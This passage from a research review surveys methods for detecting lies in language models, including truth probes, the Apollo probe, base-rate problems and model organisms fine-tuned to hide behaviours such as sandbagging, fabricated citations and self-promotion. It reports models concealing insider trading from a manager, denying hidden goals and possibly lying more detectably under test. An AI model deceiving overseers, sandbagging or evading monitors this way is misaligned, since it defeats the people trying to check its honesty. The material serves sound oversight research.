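Another design, which Cooney and colleagues call the Apollo probe, takes its labels from the instructions alone. Each training example combines a prompt that encourages honesty or deception with a factual sentence missing its last five words. The researchers train the probe on the last five remaining tokens. To score a new reply, they average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

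Cooney and colleagues also trained a follow-up probe. They told some models to answer honestly, some to lie but admit it when asked, and some to lie and deny having done so. They asked each model which country a famous city is in, then whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activations at the "yes" or "no". Because some models lied and then denied lying, the probe could not simply classify every "no" as honest.

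Hollinsworth and colleagues go further and write the follow-up answer themselves. After a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", they insert "Yes." and score the activations with a probe $f$, then do the same with "No." The *contrast score* is the difference:

$$\text{contrast} = f(\text{"Yes."}) - f(\text{"No."}).$$

If the model lied earlier, "Yes." is another lie and "No." is a confession, so the score for "Yes." minus the score for "No." should be large and positive. If the model was honest, the difference should be negative. Subtracting removes anything that raises both scores equally, such as a conversation about fraud that makes every reply look suspicious. For a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the lie would be "No.", so the subtraction is reversed.

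Hollinsworth and colleagues use some nonlinear probes. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that reads many tokens and layers together, so it can find patterns that a single direction at a single layer would miss. They compare their probes with a baseline that takes less compute and needs no activations. It measures how much more probability the model itself gives to admitting the lie than to denying it.

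### Early truth probes and the word "not"

The first of these methods to attract wide attention used no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to learn what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human judgements of what is true. They gave it pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and looked for a probe whose probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two versions minimise

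$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, so giving 0.5 to both versions adds a penalty of 0.25, while giving them 0.99 and 0.01 adds almost none. Before fitting the probe, the researchers adjusted the activations to remove the obvious difference that one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe was often over 80% accurate, but it reached only 62% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the design most chatbots now use. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) notes evidence that the paired questions accounted for much of the probe's accuracy and the formula for rather little.

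In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks using 6,084 statements labeled true or false. The statements covered six subjects, and the networks were always trained on five and tested on the sixth. They did well enough to suggest that they had found something general about truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later proposed the four standards for belief, rebuilt both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The labelled probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would have scored about 50%. Even after training on all the original statements and 550 negated ones about companies, the probes got only 53–60% of the negated scientific statements right.

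The method without labels did no better than chance. At the model's last layer, its probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. These scores satisfy the formula almost perfectly, but they track negation, not truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is general, because the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1. Checking that probabilities are consistent therefore can never single out truth.

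Marks and Tegmark suggest a plausible reason for the failure on negations. A probe may have learned to detect close association, such as that between Beijing and China. It would then do well on "Beijing is in China" and badly on "Beijing is not in China", which is false but contains the same association. They found that training on statements together with their opposites makes this shortcut less useful, and the resulting probes did better on negated sentences about other subjects.

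Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a geometric explanation. They found that true and false sentences separate along one direction when the sentences are affirmative and along another when they are negated. Let $t_A$ be the average activations of true affirmative sentences minus those of false ones, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated sentences. Up to scaling, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes a general truth direction and a direction that depends on polarity (whether the sentence is negated) as

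$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N).$$

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences uses $w = t_A = t_G + t_P$. On negated sentences, the average score of the true ones exceeds that of the false ones by

$$t_A \cdot t_N = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If the polarity direction is the longer of the two, this is negative, and the probe tends to classify true negated sentences as false. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences and using $t_G$ fixes the problem. *Truth is Universal* reports that the resulting classifier was correct on 94% of simple statements. In more realistic scenarios where the model produced the lies, it was correct 95% of the time, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for the method that uses no labels.

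The severity of the problem depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0 until about layer 10. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. The shares were equal by layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, after which a probe trained on affirmative sentences handles negation well.

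### Four conditions for catching dishonesty

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some dishonesty. A belief–output mismatch detector catches a case only if four things hold:

1. The output asserts something.
2. The model takes that assertion to be false at the time.
3. The model's activations carry this disbelief in a form that a probe can read.
4. The detector responds to the disbelief and not to something that merely tends to accompany it.

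Conditions 1 and 2 determine what such a detector can catch in principle, and conditions 3 and 4 what it catches in practice.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that those who use truth probes to find deception assume that deceiving always means lying. Such a detector would miss the assistant that lists only its 41 passing tests.

The words "at the time" matter because a prompt can change what a model believes, as seems to have happened when Gemini believed it was Qwen. Cooney and colleagues criticise earlier work for counting a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context.

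Whether a probe can read a model's true-or-false judgment from its activations depends on the statement. Poulis and colleagues found that probes worked well on simple facts, such as "Paris is in France", but less well when the model had to work something out, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. An assistant's claim about how many of its tests passed may be more like the counting task, unless the log states the total.

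The fourth condition is the hardest to check because, on settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that a probe may track the truth without measuring the model's beliefs. They imagine someone who accurately forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are derived entirely from the uncle's advice, but he believes the opposite.

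### Truth or the expected answer

A probe can fail the fourth condition while passing every test its makers give it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then a speaker asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the other one.

| Speaker | True value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
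| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers have only seen the model being honest, so they train a truth probe on conversations with allies. In those conversations the true value and the expected answer are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other, and further testing on allies can't distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

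With rivals, the two labels are opposites. The AUROC of the probe as a truth detector is the chance that a case with true value 1 scores above a case with true value 0. As a detector of the expected answer, the same probe has an AUROC equal to the chance that a case with true value 0 scores above one with true value 1. One of these must happen (ties count half to each), so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1.$$

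In one version of the game, where the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.374 as a truth probe, and therefore 0.626 as a probe for the expected answer. A reader who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, when the second might indicate that the probe was measuring something else. Natarajan and colleagues also reported 0.374 for prompted deception in a different setting, but Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains their result.

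The effect was extreme in a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned the game through rewards and lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on interactions with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on interactions with rivals. Training the probe on both, with the true value as the label, raised this to 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true value was recoverable from them.

This does not show that the model still believed the truth in any rich sense. The prompt stated the value, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of it. When Jayabahu pushed this model's activations along the recovered direction, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful, so there is no sign that the model used that direction to choose its answers. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the second probe had about twice as many training examples.

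Aliasing does not always invert a probe's scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained on conversations with allies under differently worded instructions were both perfect on new conversations with allies. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The researchers could not have determined from the honest data which probe to trust. That requires labelled lies, which anyone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may not have.

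### Recognising a behaviour without comparing anything

A probe trained directly on lies has a similar weakness. For example, if most of the lies follow an instruction to deceive, the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than anything about what the model believes.

Jayabahu calculated how often the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree. If a model lies at rate $d_h$ when told to be honest and $d_d$ when told to deceive, and both instructions are equally common, they agree in a share

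$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. For a model that always obeys, $\gamma = 1$, and the data cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. A Llama model that lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one gives $\gamma \approx 0.785$, which leaves some cases where the labels differ.

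To remove lying entirely, Jayabahu inserted replies that never mentioned the secret value, so none of them was false. A probe could still distinguish which instruction the model had received, with an AUROC of at least 0.989, which fell to 0.66–0.95 on unfamiliar conversations and wordings. Anyone who had used the instruction to label replies as lies would therefore have mistaken this probe for an excellent lie detector.

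Other shortcuts are specific to the kind of lie a detector was trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models rather than probes to classify lies. They suspect that a detector trained on sycophancy learned to recognise agreement, and one trained on sandbagging learned to recognise denials of ability. This would help explain why the detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

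A detector that works this way may still be useful, and could even catch strategic omission if planning what to leave out produces an internal trace. But its success would not show that the model disbelieved what it said, and it might stop working if the same dishonesty arose in a different way.

### What a false-alarm rate of 1% means

A detector can meet all four conditions and still produce mostly false alarms, because lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and that one answer in 1,000 is a lie. A million answers then contain 1,000 lies, of which it catches 900. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest answers. The share of alarms that are real is

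$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%.$$

On a test set where half the answers are lies, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector is equally good in both cases, but the first has far more honest answers that it can wrongly flag.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies and raise mostly false alarms. *Social Priors* (2026) used the method of Bürger and colleagues to classify true and false statements in 15 models, with a median AUROC of 0.96. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the method caught only half of the statements it was meant to detect. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than 5% of the alarms from a lie detector with those rates would be correct.

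Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also change how many lies a detector appears to catch. Cooney and colleagues replicated the study behind the Apollo probe, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

An 8% hit rate may be acceptable if someone can check each alarm, since reviewing about 12 alarms to find one lie is much less work than reading 1,000 answers. It is far too low for a system that automatically punishes or shuts down whatever it flags. For 90% of alarms to be real, a detector that catches 90% of lies could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in 10,000, and researchers would need tens of thousands of honest answers to measure a rate that low.

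## Lying on instruction

A coding assistant lies on instruction when its operator tells it to always report success and it does so after failing. A prompt can also lead a model to lie by giving it a role that requires lying.

Lying on instruction is the kind of dishonesty best suited to a belief–output mismatch detector, because the assistant makes an assertion and neutral elicitation can show that it believes otherwise. A probe must still be able to read the disbelief, and the detector must respond to the disbelief itself. The second condition is harder to meet here because every such lie comes with an order to lie or a role that calls for lying, and the detector may respond to that instead.

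Cooney and colleagues built a test set of instructed lies called Varied Deception. They kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Then they asked each question again, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that induced lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Across about 30 models, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 84% and their follow-up probe 82%, with better results on more capable models.

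### A probe trained on pretence

Researchers at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained the Apollo probe on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*). In one half of each training pair, a user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other half, a dishonest person. The same true sentence follows both instructions, cut off at a point where it could still become false.

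The researchers hoped that the difference in activations within a pair would represent an intention to deceive. They acknowledge that none of the training replies contains actual deception.

They then tested the probe on replies that Llama wrote itself:

| Test | Situation | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A character has a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
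| Trading report | A trader who used an illegal tip reports to a manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Trading follow-up | The manager asks directly about the tip | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | The prompt orders wrong answers to questions about dangerous weapons | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

Only in the sandbagging test does the prompt tell the model to deceive. In the trading tests, the prompt pressures Llama to make money, and Llama trades on the tip in a quarter of runs. Nobody tells it to hide this, but it kept hiding it 96% of the time when the manager asked. The probe therefore did well on some lies that nobody had told the model to tell. But these lies were blatant, and Llama often wrote out its plan to conceal the tip in its chain of thought. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that read only the transcripts, detected the lies roughly as well as the probe.

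The scores may also overstate how well the probe detects deception, because the researchers left out replies that were hard to label. In the role-play test, these included 84 replies that were partly true or evasive. Counting each of them as either honest or deceptive lowered the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.913.

### The corrected catch rate

A monitor would mostly see ordinary conversations, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also measured how many deceptive replies scored above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The probe's reported catch rate of at least 96% comes from this measurement.

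Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each reply and comparing the averages. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. Their corrected figure for the role-play test is 73.2%.

The drop is surprisingly large for such a small change, possibly because the highest-scoring ordinary replies are short. Suppose that 98 replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, while two have 10 tokens each and high scores. The two short replies contain only about 0.1% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can be well below both of their scores. With that lower threshold, the detector would flag 2% of ordinary replies and catch more lies. The two highest-scoring ordinary replies in the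 original study were very short. In one, Llama suggested "Banana" when a user asked it to edit the word "Appoint" incorrectly.

The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which involve no threshold. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found that the catch rate was fragile. When they read the activations two layers later, it fell to almost zero on both trading tests, though the probe could still distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones reasonably well.

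The probe also gave high scores to honest replies in these scenarios, often above the threshold. In one role-play, an employee who had exaggerated their part in a project admitted it to a manager, and the probe scored the confession higher than almost every ordinary reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception. That raises the catch rate, because ordinary conversations rarely involve deception, but it would also cause a monitor to flag a trader who tells the truth.

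In another test, left out of the main results, an auditor asked Llama whether it had done anything unethical. Llama had mass-produced favourable comments about a colleague's research, but it mentioned this only about half the time. The probe had an AUROC of 0.872 when replies that didn't mention the comments were counted as deceptive. But Llama's reasoning suggested that it had not realised the comments were a problem, in which case it held no contrary belief for the probe to detect.

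### Many directions for one lie

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for an assigned answer, either right or wrong, to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as marketing and international law. They then tested whether a linear probe could use the activations at the last token to distinguish arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones.

Accuracy depended heavily on model size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% for those with 7 billion or more. It exceeded 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step. Accuracy was highest about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

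The difference between larger and smaller models could come from the larger models' greater knowledge rather than a clearer representation of their own deception. A small model that can't identify the right answer has no basis for processing arguments for right and wrong answers differently. The filters that Boxo and colleagues describe checked whether the questions were suitable and whether each argument defended its assigned answer, but not whether the model could identify the correct answer.

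They also counted how many separate directions in the activations carried the signal. After training a probe with weights $w$, they removed its direction from every set of activations $x$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{|w|^2}\, w.$$

Since $w \cdot x' = 0$, the old probe gives every argument the same score. A new probe was then trained on what was left, and the process was repeated until no probe did better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two of the larger models.

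The signal is therefore highly redundant, which makes it easy to find but hard to interpret. Arguments for wrong and right answers may differ in confidence, vocabulary or strength of evidence, as well as in whether the model believes them. Any of these differences could account for some of the directions, so two probes could both score well while relying on different ones. Boxo and colleagues concede that asking for incorrect arguments may not produce true deception. Similarly, a student assigned the losing side of a debate isn't lying.

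### Ordered to say "Yes"

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) directly compared models' beliefs with their instructed answers to find out whether models that deny being sentient believe their denials. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32b and other models 51 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with negated versions and versions about humans. Three classifiers used the activations at the end of each question to estimate whether the model believed the true answer was "yes".

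To test the classifiers, Kaiser and Enderby ordered the model to answer "Yes" to everything, and then "No" to everything. It complied almost perfectly, even when this meant denying that humans are conscious. A good classifier's output should have continued to reflect what the model believed, whatever it was ordered to answer.

The classifier that used logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, was mostly unaffected by the order to say "Yes". Its average estimate stayed below 0.25 for statements that the model is sentient and above 0.7 for their negations, so the forced "Yes" conflicted with its estimate that the model is sentient. A second classifier used the difference between average activations. Under the order, its estimate for statements that the model is sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, so a detector based on it would have classified the forced answer as sincere.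 The third, which used the method from *Truth is Universal*, was also much more sensitive to the order than logistic regression.

All three had trained on the same data, which included questions asked under both orders. They probably differed because logistic regression can adjust its weights to cancel the effect of the order. Suppose that a correct answer of "yes" rather than "no" shifts the activations by (2, 1), and that an order to say "Yes" shifts them by (3, 0). A classifier that uses the difference of averages has weights (2, 1), so the correct answer changes its score by 5 and the order changes it by 6. Logistic regression could instead learn weights (0, 1), so that the correct answer changes the score by 1 and the order has no effect.

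Kaiser and Enderby take the stable readings as evidence that logistic regression is the more reliable method. Stability alone would be weak evidence, since a classifier that responded only to the questions' wording would be stable too. But logistic regression was also more accurate on new questions with known answers, asked under the same instructions.

By Sorensen's test, a model ordered to say "Yes" to everything still asserts its answers, provided that the user can't see the order, because someone with nothing else to go on could believe them.

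### Whether an instructed lie is a lie

The same test gives a different result when the user has asked for the falsehood. The coding assistant's user doesn't know about the operator's order and is deceived. In the pairs used to train the Apollo probe, the user reading the reply asked the model to pretend. This is more like a request for fiction, and the model probably isn't asserting anything in its own voice.

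Role-play also makes it less certain that a model believes its statement is false. Smith and colleagues warned that a model playing a character may be writing fiction, or may even adopt the character's view. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their prompts could have this effect, so they use Varied Deception mainly to compare detectors.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied what probes do in such cases. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Then they asked questions on which the character would be wrong but the model, as an ordinary assistant, consistently answered correctly. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would say by default, even if it suits the character. Their reason is practical: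 a user who reads a false answer faces much the same risk whatever produced it.

Most existing probes seemed to work at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But the true answers all came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt and scored them again. They also ran a test without role-play, in which a prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

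| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

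The Apollo probe and the follow-up probe did worse than chance when both answers had the same prompt. von Klinski and colleagues attribute this partly to the probes scoring obedience as honesty. The bracket test supports this explanation, since every probe in the first four rows scored the obedient wrong answer higher than the disobedient right one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the probe with the worst bracket score, 0.032, barely changed when the answers shared a prompt.

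Another possible explanation is that the failing probes correctly detected whether the character was lying. A committed flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying, so a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would flag this true answer. To test this, the researchers told a model to play someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not voice it. The follow-up probe's output matched the truth rather than the character's belief almost every time (0.993), and the Apollo probe's output usually did (0.747). These results count against the explanation, though a single stated belief may affect a model less than a whole character does.

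The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions where the prompt ordered a wrong answer, and the label depended only on whether the answer was correct, so the probe could not rely on whether the model had obeyed. The researchers designed the data to remove that shortcut, so its perfect bracket score is unsurprising, as they say. Its success with the characters is more informative, because it had not trained on any. This shows that true and false answers still produce different activations while a model plays a part, but not that the model disbelieves what it is saying at that moment, since the probe may be detecting general knowledge that the character doesn't share.

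### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Most lies that matter in practice will be told without an instruction to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. Some prompts then told the model to be honest or deceptive. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether it did.

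| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

The two kinds of deception have something in common. Luikham also measured the cosine between their directions in the activations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.52 for invented falsehoods and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Subtracting the instructed direction while the model was writing turned 97% of its spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 35% for random directions. The shared component therefore seems to affect what the model says, although the test involved few scenarios.

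However, probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost as well on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception missed more of the spontaneous cases. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious ones. The labels may also have contributed, because instructed replies were labelled by the order in the prompt, which a probe could learn to recognise, whereas spontaneous labels came from judging the replies. The 89.3% figure also came from the best of several ways of applying the probe. When a probe was also used to classify the type of deception, one trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

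Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a much larger gap between instructed and spontaneous lies. Their detector had an overall AUROC of 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test were spontaneous. A detector that was perfect on the instructed lies and did no better than chance on the rest would also score 0.98. When they compared each deceptive reply with an honest reply to the same question, the AUROC was at least 0.90 for instructed lies, but between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous ones, depending on the model and the detector's training data. At its working threshold, the detector flagged 2% of the spontaneous lies from Llama-3.3-70B and 9% of those from a smaller model.

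They don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the replies it missed were barely deceptive. In one, a logistics system admits to a religious leader that explosives passed through its checks undetected, in nearly the same words as the honest reply. The detector scored the two replies almost identically, which may well be correct. Luikham's scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a filtering step sorted the replies into honest and deceptive. This may have left clearer cases and so a smaller gap.

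A high score on instructed lies is therefore a poor guide to how many spontaneous lies a detector would catch. The trading tests show that a probe trained on instructions can detect flagrant lies that nobody ordered, but subtle ones may be much harder to detect. Researchers who can only produce instructed lies can follow von Klinski and colleagues in including cases where the order and the truth disagree, though even that may not be enough. On Gemma 4, a Google model, the "did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the arithmetic, private-belief and similar tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding factors probably remain to be found.

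## Lying learned in training

A coding assistant may report that all tests pass after one has failed, even though nobody told it what to report, because its training rewarded reports of success. A detector that works by recognising instructions to lie, as the Apollo probe partly seems to, may miss this learned lie because the conversation contains no such instruction.

A reader could check the log of the failed test, but a lie about the model itself may leave no evidence in the conversation. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two model organisms about the goal of promoting Bird Labs, the fictional cloud company, both denied having it, but only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The probe therefore detected an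 internal difference between the models, but not necessarily a difference in belief, since any two models with different training will have somewhat different activations.

### Belief, reflex or a changed mind

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to say that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might have come to believe that the sky is green. Or it might have learned to answer "green" by reflex, without any belief about the sky's color. The answer is the same in all three cases, but only the first involves a mismatch between belief and answer that could be detected.

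Smith and colleagues raised the same problem using the example of a dog that may whine at the door only because whining gets the door opened. If researchers label a reflex as a lie, a detector that correctly finds no mismatch between belief and statement scores worse, and a detector that responds to something else may score better.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. For three families, the makers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Models in another family give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training data. These hints don't show that the models know the word, because they could have learned which hints to give without representing it.

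The best evidence was for Gender Secret, a family of models that answer as if the user were a man, or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. Even here, the belief about the user's gender was unstable. In new situations where gender mattered, the version trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. A later version trained to assume a male user assumed one only 49% of the time.

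Part of the problem may be that Llama-3.3-70B, the most common starting point for such models, is unreliable when answering questions about itself. Before any fine-tuning, it falsely confessed on four of 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar matters. When asked about four specific hidden behaviours it didn't have, such as inventing citations, it confessed on 17.5–20% of questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model admits to goals it doesn't have, its false denials are also poor evidence that it is lying.

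### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues therefore built their own organisms from two of these more self-aware models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote each one a system prompt (instructions given to a model before a conversation) describing a hidden behaviour and how to deny it. Another model wrote roughly 2,000 questions, and the Qwen model answered them with the prompt in place. A third model lightly edited the transcripts. The researchers then deleted the prompt from them and fine-tuned the Qwen model on what was left, which taught it to behave as if the prompt were still there.

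Seven behaviours were each trained into two models. Two of the behaviours involve assuming the user's gender. The others are fabricating citations on AI safety, giving uncritical praise to anyone who appears to be a researcher at Anthropic, deflecting requests that could increase animal suffering, self-promotion under the name PRISM-4, and doing badly on maths questions in English. One of the 14 resulting organisms did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

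The researchers kept only transcripts whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief. They also tested the gender organisms on new tasks, such as the French translation. The organisms built on Qwen 3.5 used the trained gender in 60% of cases on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100%, because a good answer to these questions doesn't always depend on gender.

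The test mixes target questions, such as whether the model knows the user's gender, with control questions, such as whether it knows the user's age. The model answers no to both, but only the first answer is a lie.

These lies may still be more like instructed ones than they appear. Hollinsworth and colleagues print sample transcripts from the same organisms, in which the reasoning often includes something like the deleted prompt. The organism that invents citations writes that "the context strictly requires me to deny this behavior when asked". Its context contains no such requirement, so it seems to be recalling an instruction and then following it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their organisms probably still resemble models that have the prompt, and that lies which emerge in other ways may differ internally.

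### Good on instructed lies, poor on trained ones

They tested four detectors. Two were the Apollo probe and the follow-up probe, both retrained on each model. The third asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to its reply and feeds a classifier the model's relative preference for "yes" on each. It works if lying shifts these later answers consistently. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.

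All four detectors did better at catching the instructed lies in Varied Deception when the model was more capable. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The Apollo probe, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 64% on the small Qwen3-4B and 95% on the much stronger GLM-4.7.

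At least part of the judge's improvement has a simpler explanation. The judge scored only 52–60% on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes a separate chain of thought, and at least 74% on every other model. Those four models are also among the least capable in the set.

Trained lies were much harder for the other three detectors to detect. The table compares their median results on the organisms with their results on instructed lies by the models the organisms were built from.

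| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached 82%, helped by the selection of lies that the chain of thought gave away.

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, but its balanced accuracy of 52% is not, because Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. If it also flagged only 1% of the honest answers in this test, that balanced accuracy would mean it caught only 5% of the lies. The lies did tend to score higher than the honest answers, but rarely above the threshold.

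To test whether training caused the low scores, the researchers used the Gender Secret prompt to instruct the original Qwen 3.5 27B to tell the same lies. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, with balanced accuracies of 50% and 51%. They seem to fail because of this style of lie, in which a model denies knowing something, rather than because of training. The follow-up probe scored 85%, so fine-tuning probably did cause its lower score on the fine-tuned model.

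That leaves open what fine-tuning changed. It might have made the denial partly automatic, so that the model no longer represents it as false while writing it. Or the model might still represent it as false, but in a form that a simple probe at one layer cannot detect.

### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues judge these results against two hopes. The *weak hope* is that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing models. The *strong hope* is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes.

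One argument for settling for the weak hope is that the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model might also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it. Even an honest answer would not reveal that goal, so auditors would have to look for it directly anyway.

The argument for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals. To carry out a plan across many separate conversations, a model must keep to the same goal in each one and avoid getting caught. One harmful action might be a mistake that never recurs, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would suggest it will try again.

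Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak one is still plausible. Their tests may have been too easy for the detectors, because nobody trained the model organisms to evade them. A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector and lie more detectably during the test than afterwards.

### More training data and bigger probes

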